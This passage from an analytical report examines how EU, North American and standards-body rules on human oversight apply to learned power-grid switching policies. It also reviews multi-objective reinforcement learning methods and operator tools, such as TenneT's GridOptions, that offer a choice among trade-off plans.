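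The argument for keeping a tool that proposes switching out of the high-risk class starts with an example in *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk. In the example, a system predicts an outage and alerts the control centre, where the operator can switch loads to prevent it. The Commission considers this low-risk because the software does not act by itself, only adds to the operator's options, and causes no outage if it raises a false alarm. Similarly, it places software that analyses traffic flow outside the high-risk class as long as the software changes nothing, but includes software that adjusts the traffic lights. By analogy, a tool that proposes switching would be outside the class, while a learned policy that operates the switches would be inside. The July amendment's exclusion of "user assistance" also supports this reading.

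But the same page classes some systems as high-risk even though they only inform people. One detects anomalies in grid data to support people's decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. Another translates conversations between a transport control centre and drivers, and does not act on the infrastructure. The legislators evidently expected some advisory systems to be high-risk, because Article 14 of the Act warns of over-reliance particularly where high-risk systems provide "information or recommendations".

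The outage warning is also a poor comparison for a switching proposal. A false alarm only leads an operator to check a healthy grid, but carrying out a bad proposal changes the grid, and Fuxjäger and colleagues' tests showed that this can make it worse.

The Commission's examples also conflict on whether a system that the infrastructure doesn't need can be a safety component. The Commission excludes a predictive maintenance system for roads partly because the road network can function without it. It includes a system that spots heavy loads on weak bridges, even though managing the bridges does not require it, and compares that system to an emergency button. Recital 55 defines safety components partly as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, so the bridge example follows the law more closely. Neither the draft nor final guidelines are binding, and the Commission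 acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A tool's purpose is a better guide to whether it is a safety component than the presence of an operator. A tool sold to reduce redispatch costs, whose proposals all pass through the company's own contingency analysis, is probably not a safety component. A tool sold to keep the grid N-1 secure has a safety purpose, and its provider would struggle to argue that an operator's approval changes that. Many tools serve both purposes. The amendment excludes only systems intended *solely* for purposes such as optimisation, so this exclusion does not cover them. It also does not cover a policy set in which one policy saves money and another keeps more spare line capacity for security.

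The European Commission would disregard a clause in a provider's terms of service that rules out high-risk uses if the provider's examples or advertising promote those uses. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expects this exception to matter little for critical infrastructure, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than preparatory work.

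If a proposal tool falls outside the high-risk class, little of the Act applies to it. Its provider and the network company must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI. The European Union weakened this duty in July; it previously required them to ensure that staff knew enough.

### What Article 14 requires of the design

Article 14 addresses the provider. The system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider may build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

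- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. The Act does require approval in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data. At least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required approval for power grids too, but did not.

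The safe state is the hardest item for a learned policy. A lift can stop between floors without falling, but a grid keeps carrying power after its policy stops, in whatever arrangement the policy left it. If an operator stopped Krame Kadurha and colleagues' competition controller during a storm, the lines it had disconnected on purpose would stay disconnected. Dmitruka and Freivalds's do-nothing runs showed that leaving the grid alone is not safe either. A stop procedure for a grid therefore needs a plan for what happens next, such as a tested switching sequence that returns the network to a familiar arrangement.

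The requirement to interpret the output is also harder to meet for a policy than for a single proposal, because the operator has to know how the policy tends to behave over a whole day. Article 14 lets the provider decide how to supply this knowledge, and the standards that should help are late. According to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

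### What Article 26 requires of the network company

Under Article 26, the network company, as deployer, must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If the company has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep logs and report serious incidents.

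An operator who can see that a policy is switching too often, but needs a manager's permission to stop it, lacks the "authority" to oversee it that the Article requires. The operator would need to be able to act independently, as ERCOT's transmission operators already can when they cut off customers.

The company can otherwise organise oversight as it likes. It could put one person in charge of the policy on every shift, or give the task to an engineer who watches several control rooms. Both arrangements could comply, though control would be very different in practice.

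A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, as the European Commission notes. If a company finds that a policy it bought switches too much and retrains it with a different reward, this might be a substantial modification, and the company would then have to show that the new version meets the design requirements. Choosing among several policies that the provider has already tested and documented should avoid this problem, because the Act counts a change as substantial only if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it. A set of such policies would still give the company some control over the trade-off.

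### How far the Act puts people in command

The Act uses the term "human oversight", not "human-in-command" or "human-in-the-loop". The nearest phrase is in recital 73, which says that people should be able to make informed decisions on "if, when and how to intervene". Muller had used nearly the same words in 2017 about whether to use AI in the first place, whereas the Act applies them to someone watching a system that is already running.

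Measured against the four tests of command, the duties cover running systems better than the decisions that come before.

| Test | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the use | Overseers can decide against using the system in a particular situation | Who decides to adopt it, and for how long |
| People set the objectives and limits | The provider states the intended purpose and the limits of performance | Whether anyone at the network company has a say in the trade-off |
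| People can withdraw the system | A stop procedure that leads to a safe state, and suspension if a risk appears | Whether operators practise running the network without it |
| People can be named as answerable | The company assigns oversight to competent people with authority | Who cleared the policy and who set its limits |

The biggest gap is that the network company doesn't have to consider a policy's objectives. A provider could choose the weights in the policy's reward, describe the result accurately in the manual and deliver a single policy with a stop button. The network company could then meet every duty in Article 26 without anyone there having considered how much switching they would accept to reduce redispatch. Recital 73 helps a little with limits by calling for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but it doesn't say that the deployer should set them.

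Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's November guidelines on another part of the Act, under which a deployer takes responsibility for "the decision to deploy the system" and for how it is used. This makes the company responsible for its decision to adopt a system but does not require it to make that decision carefully. Article 27 comes closest to requiring a formal decision, because some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but it exempts critical infrastructure.

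Providers of high-risk systems must have a written framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, but deployers have no equivalent duty. A company that trains its own control policies would have to write such a framework, so it would come closer to naming the people answerable for them than a company that buys the same policies from a supplier.

### Who may give operating orders

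Binding rules for the electricity sector fill some of these gaps. The main one in the EU is Regulation 2017/1485, which is law even though it is called a guideline on electricity transmission system operation. It makes each transmission company responsible for managing violations of its security limits and lists the "remedial actions" the company may use, including redispatch and changes in how the lines connect. The company remains responsible whether a person or a program picks the action.

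The regulation also requires a company to activate the most effective and economically efficient remedial actions. The company must consider the risk that an action fails, including a failure or short circuit caused by a topology change, and prefer actions that leave the most capacity for trade between price zones. These criteria overlap with the aims that a policy set would trade against each other. An operator could not lawfully choose a policy that avoids all switching only because switching is unfamiliar, if the resulting redispatch cost far more and brought no gain in security. The people who set a policy's objectives must therefore work within those already set by law, though words like "efficient" leave them considerable room.

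The same regulation requires every transmission company to have a business continuity plan for the loss of critical tools. If a learned policy became one of these tools, the plan would have to say how operators would manage without it. This requirement goes further than the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, and it applies whether or not the policy is high-risk under that Act.

North American rules specify who gives the order. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires a transmission company to keep its area reliable, either by acting itself or by issuing "Operating Instructions". Generators and local distributors must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment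 or legal requirements.

NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by "operating personnel" responsible for real-time operation, and excludes discussion of possible options for solving a problem. So when a tool proposes five configurations, there is no Operating Instruction until an operator, who must hold a NERC certificate, gives the command.

TOP-001 also lets a transmission company act on its own equipment, and the definition does not prevent the company from automating those actions. But the definition presupposes that a person gives any orders to other companies. A learned policy that opens the company's own circuit breakers would therefore fit more easily into the American rules than one that tells a power station's staff to reduce output. The distinction is less clear in practice, because ERCOT's dispatch program already sends set points to generators automatically.

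European air traffic control does not yet have binding rules on AI, but Regulation 2017/373 already requires service providers to assess the safety of any change to their "functional system" before they introduce it. That system includes people and procedures as well as equipment. Both software that decides when to split a sector and the procedure for choosing its settings would need such an assessment.

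The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in non-binding documents. Its 2024 concept paper distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them and more advanced automation. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it offers little direct help with certifying a learned policy. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would support the aviation counterpart of the AI Act's requirements.

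### The 2025 advice on operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the systems behind a grid control room. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI there. The American and Australian cyber security agencies led the work, with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the American agency, sets out four principles for companies that own and run infrastructure:

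1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff in them.
2. Consider whether there is a good case for using AI in the setting at all, and manage the risks from data and suppliers.
3. Establish governance, testing and assurance.
4. Build oversight and failsafe practices into the AI and the systems that use it.

The second principle covers a question that the AI Act leaves to the company. A network company following the advice would compare a learned policy with other ways of doing the job before adopting it. The alternatives might include more staff or a controller without a learned rule, like the one Krame Kadurha and colleagues built.

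The agencies' examples give AI limited control. At the lowest levels, a local controller may use a trained model to balance load or maintain a known safe state. At the supervisory levels, where a grid operator works, AI detects faults, predicts maintenance needs or makes recommendations, and people decide what to do. None of the supervisory examples resembles a policy that switches a network by itself, but the advice does not rule one out, and it explicitly covers reinforcement learning.

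The agencies warn that false alarms from an AI system add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes. They also list two problems with the models themselves. Some become less accurate as conditions change, and some make decisions nobody can explain, which makes errors harder to correct and audits harder to carry out. The agencies recommend monitoring and oversight mechanisms for both problems.

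CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it, and may lose the ability to run equipment by hand. They recommend staff education as the remedy. People need these skills to keep running the network after they withdraw a learned control policy, and the AI Act's stop button doesn't guarantee that they can. The CISA guidance is advisory, so a company would break no rule by ignoring it.

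The agencies say the companies that own and run the infrastructure are responsible for managing these risks, even when a supplier provides the AI. The agencies also use "safety" to mean only the prevention of physical harm to people and property, and treat cyber security separately. This distinction is useful for learned policies because a company could pass every security audit and still have a safety problem. An attacker who changes a policy's training data creates a security problem, but a policy with a badly designed reward could overload a line without any attacker being involved.

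### A standard for taking back control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024 by the two main international standards bodies, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Following it doesn't give a company the legal presumption of complying with the AI Act, because it isn't a harmonised standard under the Act. A network company can still make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

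The specification describes control as passing between the system and whoever takes over. The people taking over must be able to observe the system's state, and the system needs defined ways of moving from one state to another. The handover takes time and effort, which the specification calls its cost, and it may go wrong. Designers have to plan for that uncertainty and then test whether the transfer works.

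For a grid, this is more practical than requiring only a stop button. Suppose a policy has completed two of three planned switching actions when the operator takes over. The second action may have left a line close to its limit, and the third would have reduced the line's load. The operator needs to know that a third action was due, how long the line can wait, and whether to finish the sequence or undo it. If working this out takes eight minutes and the line will trip in six, the stop button does not give the operator real control. A company could measure both times in a simulator and refuse to approve any policy that leaves too little time for a handover.

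Under the international standards, a system is controllable if "a human or another external agent" can intervene in it. That agent may be another program, so a policy that a second program can always interrupt would count as controllable even if no person ever took part. The specification can help a company check whether a policy can be withdrawn, but the company still has to decide who may withdraw it.

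## How can one system learn several policies with different trade-offs?

To choose between security, switching and redispatch, operators need policies that differ in those respects. The obvious way to produce them is for engineers to guess how much each aim should count in the reward, train a policy, watch what it does, then adjust the guess and train again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this semi-blind because the engineers stop at the first acceptable policy and never learn how good the untried ones were. The right weights are also hard to guess, because doubling the reward for power output, for example, doesn't double the output. This method also leaves engineers to decide how much of one aim to give up for another, which Hayes and colleagues think the people responsible for the system should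 decide.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the aims separate during training and produces a set of policies. People then choose from the set instead of guessing the right trade-off beforehand. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) call this the decision support scenario in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, and argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. A committee that cannot agree how many megawatts of spare capacity a switching action is worth may still agree on which policy's results it prefers.

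### Rewards and values as lists

At each step, the agent receives a list of rewards, called a vector, with one number for each aim. On a grid, the first number might measure spare line capacity and the second might fall with every switching action. The value of a policy, written V, is then also a vector, containing the usual expected discounted sum of rewards for each aim.

Unlike two single numbers, two vectors cannot always be ranked. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Policies that no other policy dominates are Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front.

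To rank the policies on the front, somebody has to turn each vector back into one number, a step called scalarisation. The usual way is a weighted sum:

w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Once they are fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best policy, because the weighted sum of the rewards is itself a single reward.

A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every possible choice of weights. It is often smaller than the Pareto front, and engineers can build it with learning algorithms they already have. But it can leave out a policy that an operator would want.

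### A good policy that no weights select

Suppose training could produce three policies, with values for security margin and for few switchings. Higher is better on both.

- A has the value (10, 2). It keeps large margins and switches a lot.
- B has the value (5, 5.5).
- D has the value (2, 9). It hardly switches and keeps thin margins.

All three are Pareto-optimal. If w is the weight on security, and 1 − w the weight on few switchings, they score as follows:

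A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 5w + 5.5(1 − w) = 5.5 − 0.5w

D: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

A and D tie when 2 + 8w = 9 − 7w, which gives w = 7/15, and both then score about 5.73. A scores higher than that when security has more weight, and D does when it has less, so the better of the two never scores below about 5.73. B never scores above 5.5, so it isn't the best policy at any weight. The convex coverage set therefore contains only A and D.

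Suppose an operator needs at least 5 on both objectives, because a storm is coming and the circuit breakers are due for maintenance. Only B qualifies. If the company computed a convex coverage set, the operator would see A and D and never learn that B was possible. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example from mining. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies all the clients, although no pair of prices makes it the most profitable.

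Defenders of the coverage set can answer that B is unnecessary if the company may mix policies. Running A and D on alternate days gives an average of (6, 5.5), which has more security than B and no more switching. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that, if policies may act at random, the policies that are best for some weights are enough to construct every Pareto-optimal one. According to *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026), randomised policies make the set of achievable values a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Mixing A and D therefore fills the dent between them where B lies.

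The mixture meets the operator's minimum of 5 on average but misses it every day, because A scores 2 for few switchings and D scores 2 for security. Let u be 1 if both scores reach 5, and 0 otherwise. Applying u to the average scores gives u(6, 5.5) = 1, while applying u to each day's scores and then averaging gives 0. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines coverage sets separately for these two ways of judging.

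The right calculation depends on the person's needs. Hayes and colleagues compare a commuter who wants to balance time and cost over many journeys with one who wants that balance on every journey. A maintenance department may care about the average number of switchings over a year. For security, however, the operator has to judge each day separately, because spare capacity on Wednesday cannot relieve an overload on Tuesday. Alternating at random would also treat identical mornings differently, which would be hard to explain to the next shift.

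A policy's value is an average over many days, so in practice B might also miss the minimum on some days. The company would have to check how B's results vary from day to day before offering it.

Engineers who know about the minimum in advance can find B in two ways. They can make the minimum a constraint, so that any policy that misses it ranks below every policy that meets it. Or they can score policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, roughly as the Tchebycheff function described by Roijers and colleagues does. If the ideal is (10, 9) and each aim has a weight of one half, the largest weighted shortfall is 3.5 for A, 4 for D and 2.5 for B, so B ranks first. However, standard learning algorithms rely on a policy's score being the sum of its scores at each step, and a score based on the largest shortfall is not.

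The number of policies a company needs depends on the shape of the front. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) distinguishes a straight front, which mixtures of two extreme policies can cover, from one that curves outwards, which needs policies in between. With more than two aims, some may conflict along a straight front and others along a curved one. On a front that curves inwards, like the one in the example, mixtures of the extremes beat the policy in between, B, on average, so B matters only to someone who judges each day separately.

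The engineers' search method limits which policies the operator can choose from. The weighted sum has already removed the compromise between A and D, although the two are far enough apart to look like a generous choice. The company should therefore ask operators before training starts what minimums they need, and keep every Pareto-optimal policy that training happens to produce, including those that no choice of weights would select.

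### Deep optimistic linear support, step by step

Each training run is expensive, so the choice of weights matters. Trying evenly spaced weights wastes runs wherever the same policy keeps winning. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm that uses the policies found so far to decide which weights to try next. With the example above, it works like this:

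1. Train at the extremes. With all the weight on security, training finds A. With all the weight on few switchings, it finds D.
2. Find the corner weights. Plot the score of the best known policy against w. The line falls along D until w = 7/15 and then rises along A. The corner between them is the only place where the line changes direction.
3. Estimate the possible gain there. If A really is the best policy for security, no policy can exceed 10 on that aim, and if D is the best for few switchings, none can exceed 9. So an undiscovered policy could at most be worth (10, 9), which scores about 9.47 at the corner. The known policies score 5.73, so the gain could be as much as 3.73. When there are several corners, the one with the largest possible gain comes first.
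4. Train a policy at that corner weight and measure its value on each aim separately.
5. Keep the policy if it beats all the others at some weight. Suppose training finds one worth (7, 7). It scores 7 at the corner, so it joins the set and creates two new corners, at w = 2/7 and w = 5/8. The algorithm then goes back to step 3.
6. Stop when no corner offers a large enough gain, or when the training budget runs out.

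If training at 7/15 finds only A or D again, the search ends. Even if a run happened to produce B, step 5 would discard it.

The estimate in step 3 is only a guide, because training may not have found the best policy for a given set of weights. Mossalam and colleagues save training time by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest weights, since similar weights tend to need similar policies. Copying everything except the last layer worked better than copying the whole network.

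One of their tests used a game in which a submarine collects treasure, with richer treasures further away. They changed the treasures' values so that the best route to each one would belong to the convex coverage set. That was reasonable for testing whether the algorithm finds the whole set, but a network company can't adjust its grid so that all the best trade-offs belong to it.

### One policy with adjustable weights

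Engineers can train one network instead of several by giving it the weights on the objectives as an input, along with the state of the system. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each training run of the game or simulation uses new, randomly drawn weights, and the network learns to act well for whichever weights it receives. After training, a person can change the weights at any time, even mid-run, without retraining the network.

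Training one system for several trade-offs can save a great deal of computing. In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026), one training run for a heavy vehicle's engine controls covered 32 settings of the weights with the computing needed to train for one. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) applies the same idea to traffic lights that give priority to public transport.

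However, raising the weight on an aim may not improve the network's results on it. de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained agents on three video games and then ran each adjustable agent with 30 different settings. They measured whether a higher weight on an aim went with better results on it, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The weights worked in Tetris, where the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three aims. In a battle game, one weight had almost no effect (0.06). In Snake, raising one weight clearly worsened the results on its aim (−0.66).

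The usual measures of quality did not reveal this. The most common one, hypervolume, is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats, measured from a poor reference point. In the three-policy example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, including the compromise policy B raises the hypervolume from 34 to 44.5. But hypervolume does not measure whether a given setting leads to the right policy. In two of the three games, an ordinary agent that could not receive weights had a larger hypervolume than the adjustable one.

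The Snake result is alarming for a control room because an operator who moves a slider towards "less switching" and gets more of it has lost control of the trade-off. A good overall score would hide the fault. Separate policies avoid this problem because the company can measure each one and label it by what it does. A slider also has too many positions to test them all. A sensible compromise would be to train one adjustable network, fix perhaps five settings, and test each as if it were a separate policy.

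### A policy set for a small power grid

Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, used deep optimistic linear support to learn switching policies. The team came from the transmission companies 50Hertz and TenneT and from Delft University of Technology, and knew of no earlier policy set for this task. It trained with three rewards:

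- Line loading. Each line earns the square of its spare capacity, and an overloaded line earns nothing. A slight overload therefore counts the same as a severe one.
- Topological deviation. The agent earns a reward while every substation is in its default arrangement, a small penalty when a few are not, and a larger penalty beyond a set number.
- Switching frequency. The agent earns most when it has not switched during the current interval, such as an hour or a day, and pays a growing penalty as the actions add up.

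The test grid has five substations. Each scenario lasts a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps. The team used 16 scenarios for training, 2 for validation and 2 for testing, and repeated the experiments from up to 20 random starting points.

Lautenbacher and colleagues first compared the quality of the policy set with a baseline of policies trained at the extreme weights and at randomly chosen weights.

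| Measure | Deep optimistic linear support | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 44.62 | 37.35 |
| Gaps between neighbouring policies (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Distance from the best-known front (lower is better) | 0.84 | 2.22 |

The difference in hypervolume means little, because the standard deviations were 27 and 32. The other two results are clearer and suggest that choosing weights systematically gives an operator a more even range of options, though the "best-known front" came from pooling the two methods' own results.

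The set also showed how the aims conflict. Staying close to the default arrangement left less spare line capacity. Less switching could leave the grid away from its default for longer, because returning to the default takes a switching action. Someone who asked for "as little intervention as possible" would have to say whether they meant less switching or staying close to the default.

The second comparison tested one policy from each set against a policy trained on line loading alone. It measured the percentage of the week that each policy kept the grid running. In two of the three conditions, a simulated attacker disconnected lines at random.

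| Line losses | Policy from the set | Single-objective policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83 | 82.66 | 12.17 |
| Up to two a day | 97.68 | 58.61 | 39.07 |
| Up to four a day | 90.33 | 66.47 | 23.86 |

The paper prints the first difference as 10.17, which does not match its figures. The policy set also did better with less training. Its policy lasted 95.27% of the week against 73.39% with half the training, and 90.44% against 84.95% with three quarters.

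The comparison behind these figures favors the policy sets. Lautenbacher and colleagues picked the longest-surviving policy from each set, excluding those trained at the extreme weights, while the single-objective method had only one attempt. If ten policies are equally good and luck moves their survival with a standard deviation of five points, the best of the ten will beat a typical one by nearly eight points on average. Repeating the experiment from other starting points doesn't remove this advantage, because the selection happens every time. Lautenbacher and colleagues also don't report which weeks they used for the selection. If they used the test weeks, the advantage is larger still. A fairer test would train the single-objective policy equally often and also pick the version that survived longest.

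Luck of this kind could explain much of the 12-point gap without line losses, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points. But the results are erratic in other ways. The single-objective policy lasted longer with four losses a day than with two. The policy from the set did better with some losses than with none, and slightly better with half the training than with all of it. These oddities are unsurprising with only two test weeks on a grid of five substations, and they make the exact size of any gap unreliable.

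The advantage may still be real. Lautenbacher and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a policy that switches less and stays near the default arrangement may leave the grid better able to survive the loss of a line. But adding aims doesn't always help. In Zetto and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a composite reward collapsed much earlier than one rewarded only for survival.

How the policy was selected matters more for human command than the scores. An algorithm chose it based only on survival, and no operator saw the set. The experiment therefore shows that a policy set can contain a robust policy, but it doesn't test whether an operator would recognise that policy or choose a different one for a good reason. Lautenbacher and colleagues call the case studies initial and want to test larger grids, redispatch and operating costs next.

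### On real grids, sets of plans

A paper with "multi-objective" in its title may still train only one policy, with one fixed trade-off. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Multi-objective Transmission Switching* (2025) adds up generation cost, voltage, losses, congestion and disconnected customers with fixed weights, and trains one policy on the total. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) uses a fixed coefficient to combine line limits with the damping of oscillations. Its agent earned the highest total reward over 500 unseen load patterns, but an operator could not use it to get a different balance between the two objectives.

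*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing multi-objective learning methods cannot handle the number of states and actions on a real grid. It proposes a method with two phases. The first trains a single agent with fixed weights. In one version, 70% of the weight goes to the number of following hours for which an arrangement would stay secure, and the rest to two measures of line loading. The trained agent then suggests an arrangement for each hour of the next day. In the second phase, a planner searches for the best times to switch to the suggested arrangements, allowing one change, then two, and so on up to 24. It drops the dominated plans and returns the rest.

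The team tested this on historical data from TenneT, for a network with 1,338 lines and about 100,000 permitted arrangements, and trained the method on 50 days. A day counted as solved if at least one plan kept all lines within their limits after any single failure. The method solved all 31 test days from the same period and more than 75% of 181 later days, and took four to seven minutes to produce the plans. The drop on later days matters for any learned component, because a control room uses it only on days after the training period.

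Here the agent is a learned policy, but the operator receives fixed plans. The operator can trade line loading against the number of switchings, but every arrangement in the plans comes from one agent whose weights the engineers chose. An arrangement that this agent never suggests cannot appear in any plan, which is a milder version of the problem with policy B.

Other planners use no learning. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) computed every Pareto-optimal trade-off for one heavily congested day on part of the Dutch grid. They used four aims from TenneT's GridOptions project: the worst line loading after a single failure, the number of extra busbar splits, the number of changes during the day, and the hours spent away from the default arrangement.

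The algorithm divides the day into blocks within which the arrangement stays the same, because choosing among tens of thousands of arrangements separately for each of 24 hours would create too many combinations to search. With two changes, for example, there are only 23 × 22 ÷ 2 = 253 ways to divide the day into three blocks. For each block, the algorithm looks up the arrangement with the lowest worst-case loading. Once the power flow calculations were done, the search took less than three minutes. It found 83 different trade-offs, which more than 163 million plans could achieve.

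Groeneveld and colleagues then gave the same problem to an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best plans. The best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs after half an hour. It found no plan that kept every line within its limits after a single failure, although such plans existed, including one type with a single change. An operator who saw only the algorithm's plans could have concluded that switching would not solve the problem and paid for redispatch, because nothing on the screen would have shown that better options were missing. The exact method avoids this, but only for the arrangements and aims it is given. Groeneveld and colleagues tested it on one day with a simplified calculation of power flows.

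ToOp is the closest of these tools to being used. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that planners at two European transmission companies are evaluating it. ToOp sorts candidate arrangements into 552 cells according to how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move. It compares each candidate only with others in the same cell. It therefore keeps an arrangement with moderate switching even if no weighting of loading against switching would favour it, so this kind of search could keep an option like B.

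On one of the two test grids, the best arrangement cut overloads from 2,637 to 905 megawatts by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Another cut them to 918 megawatts with only the two disconnections. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler one, since the difference barely exceeds the usual forecast error. A program that returned only the best-scoring arrangement would not have given them that choice. Only 16.9% of the candidates on this grid passed the final, more accurate check, so that check can't be skipped.

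A varied menu also gives some protection when the score is wrong. Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?*, ran ToOp's search on two test grids and then calculated the redispatch cost of the results. When the search scored arrangements by how far they reduced overloads, as ToOp does by default, the top-scoring one often made redispatch more expensive. On the 118-node grid, the menu usually included a cheaper arrangement ranked lower. On the 793-node grid, no option on the menu beat leaving the grid alone. Including redispatch cost in the score helped more than calculating the power flows more accurately. Operators would need to see each option's estimated redispatch cost, because the ranking could mislead them.

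| Work | Largest test | What the operator would receive | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lautenbacher and colleagues | Grid with 5 substations | Learned policies | Produces every policy |
| El Manyari and colleagues | TenneT data, 1,338 lines | Fixed plans for the next day | One agent suggests arrangements |
| Groeneveld and colleagues | Part of the Dutch grid, one day | Fixed plans for the next day | None |
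| Westerbeck and colleagues | Two European grids, one moment each | Fixed arrangements | None |

So a network company could already show its operators a varied set of plans for a real grid, but the only demonstrated set of learned switching policies runs on a grid of five substations. The planning results do not prove that larger policy sets would work, because a plan needs to suit only one forecast, whereas a policy has to produce sensible actions in every situation it meets and takes more scenarios to test. The planning methods could still help with that testing. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest using their exact results as a benchmark for learned methods and as examples for an agent to learn from.

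Rail and air traffic are further behind. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to rescheduling trains, but there seems to be no published set of learned policies for a rail dispatcher or air traffic supervisor to choose from. The nearest transport example is the adjustable controller for traffic lights, where mistakes have milder consequences, such as a delayed bus.

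## What happens when operators are given several options to choose from?

Operators at the Dutch transmission company TenneT already use a tool called GridOptions to choose from a list of optimised plans for the next day. Because these are plans rather than learned policies, GridOptions can show how operators cope with several options, but not whether they can judge a policy whose actions nobody can read in advance.

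### GridOptions at TenneT

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Cheap land there has attracted solar parks, and operators face unfamiliar power flows. They can reconfigure nine substations. Each evening they check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload any part of the grid, and they can wait about an hour for the tool's answer.

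The tool has five objectives:

- low line loading with all equipment working
- low line loading after the loss of any single element
- few times of day at which anything switches
- few open busbar couplers, the switches that join a substation's busbars
- few changes between one arrangement and the next.

The last three objectives keep a plan simple. Switching wears equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error, as Groeneveld and colleagues note. Redispatch cost is not among the objectives.

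The tool produces its list in five steps:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement at every hour, using a simplified method. An arrangement may have at most three open couplers, and each busbar needs at least two lines or transformers.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours in a row.
3. It draws many random sets of weights for the objectives and finds the best few plans for each set. It adds plans that keep a single arrangement all day.
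4. It groups the plans by the substations they change, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it keeps the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few with very little switching. This leaves 20 to 30 plans.
5. It recalculates the flows for those plans with the more accurate program that operators already use, and displays the results.

Without the grouping, the best 25 plans might all change the same two substations at slightly different hours. The whole list would then be useless whenever one of those substations was under maintenance.

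Each plan has a row on the screen with its highest line loading for every hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above the warning thresholds. One row shows the default plan, with all couplers closed, which operators prefer whenever it is feasible. In one example, the failure of a single element under the default plan would have overloaded lines for many hours. A plan that changed two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one hour.

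Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, according to Viebahn and colleagues. A line at 115% of its limit would then fall to between 92% and 104%, so switching alone would sometimes bring it within the limit. This is an early impression from the tool's developers, who do not say how many days it is based on or how often operators adopted a plan.

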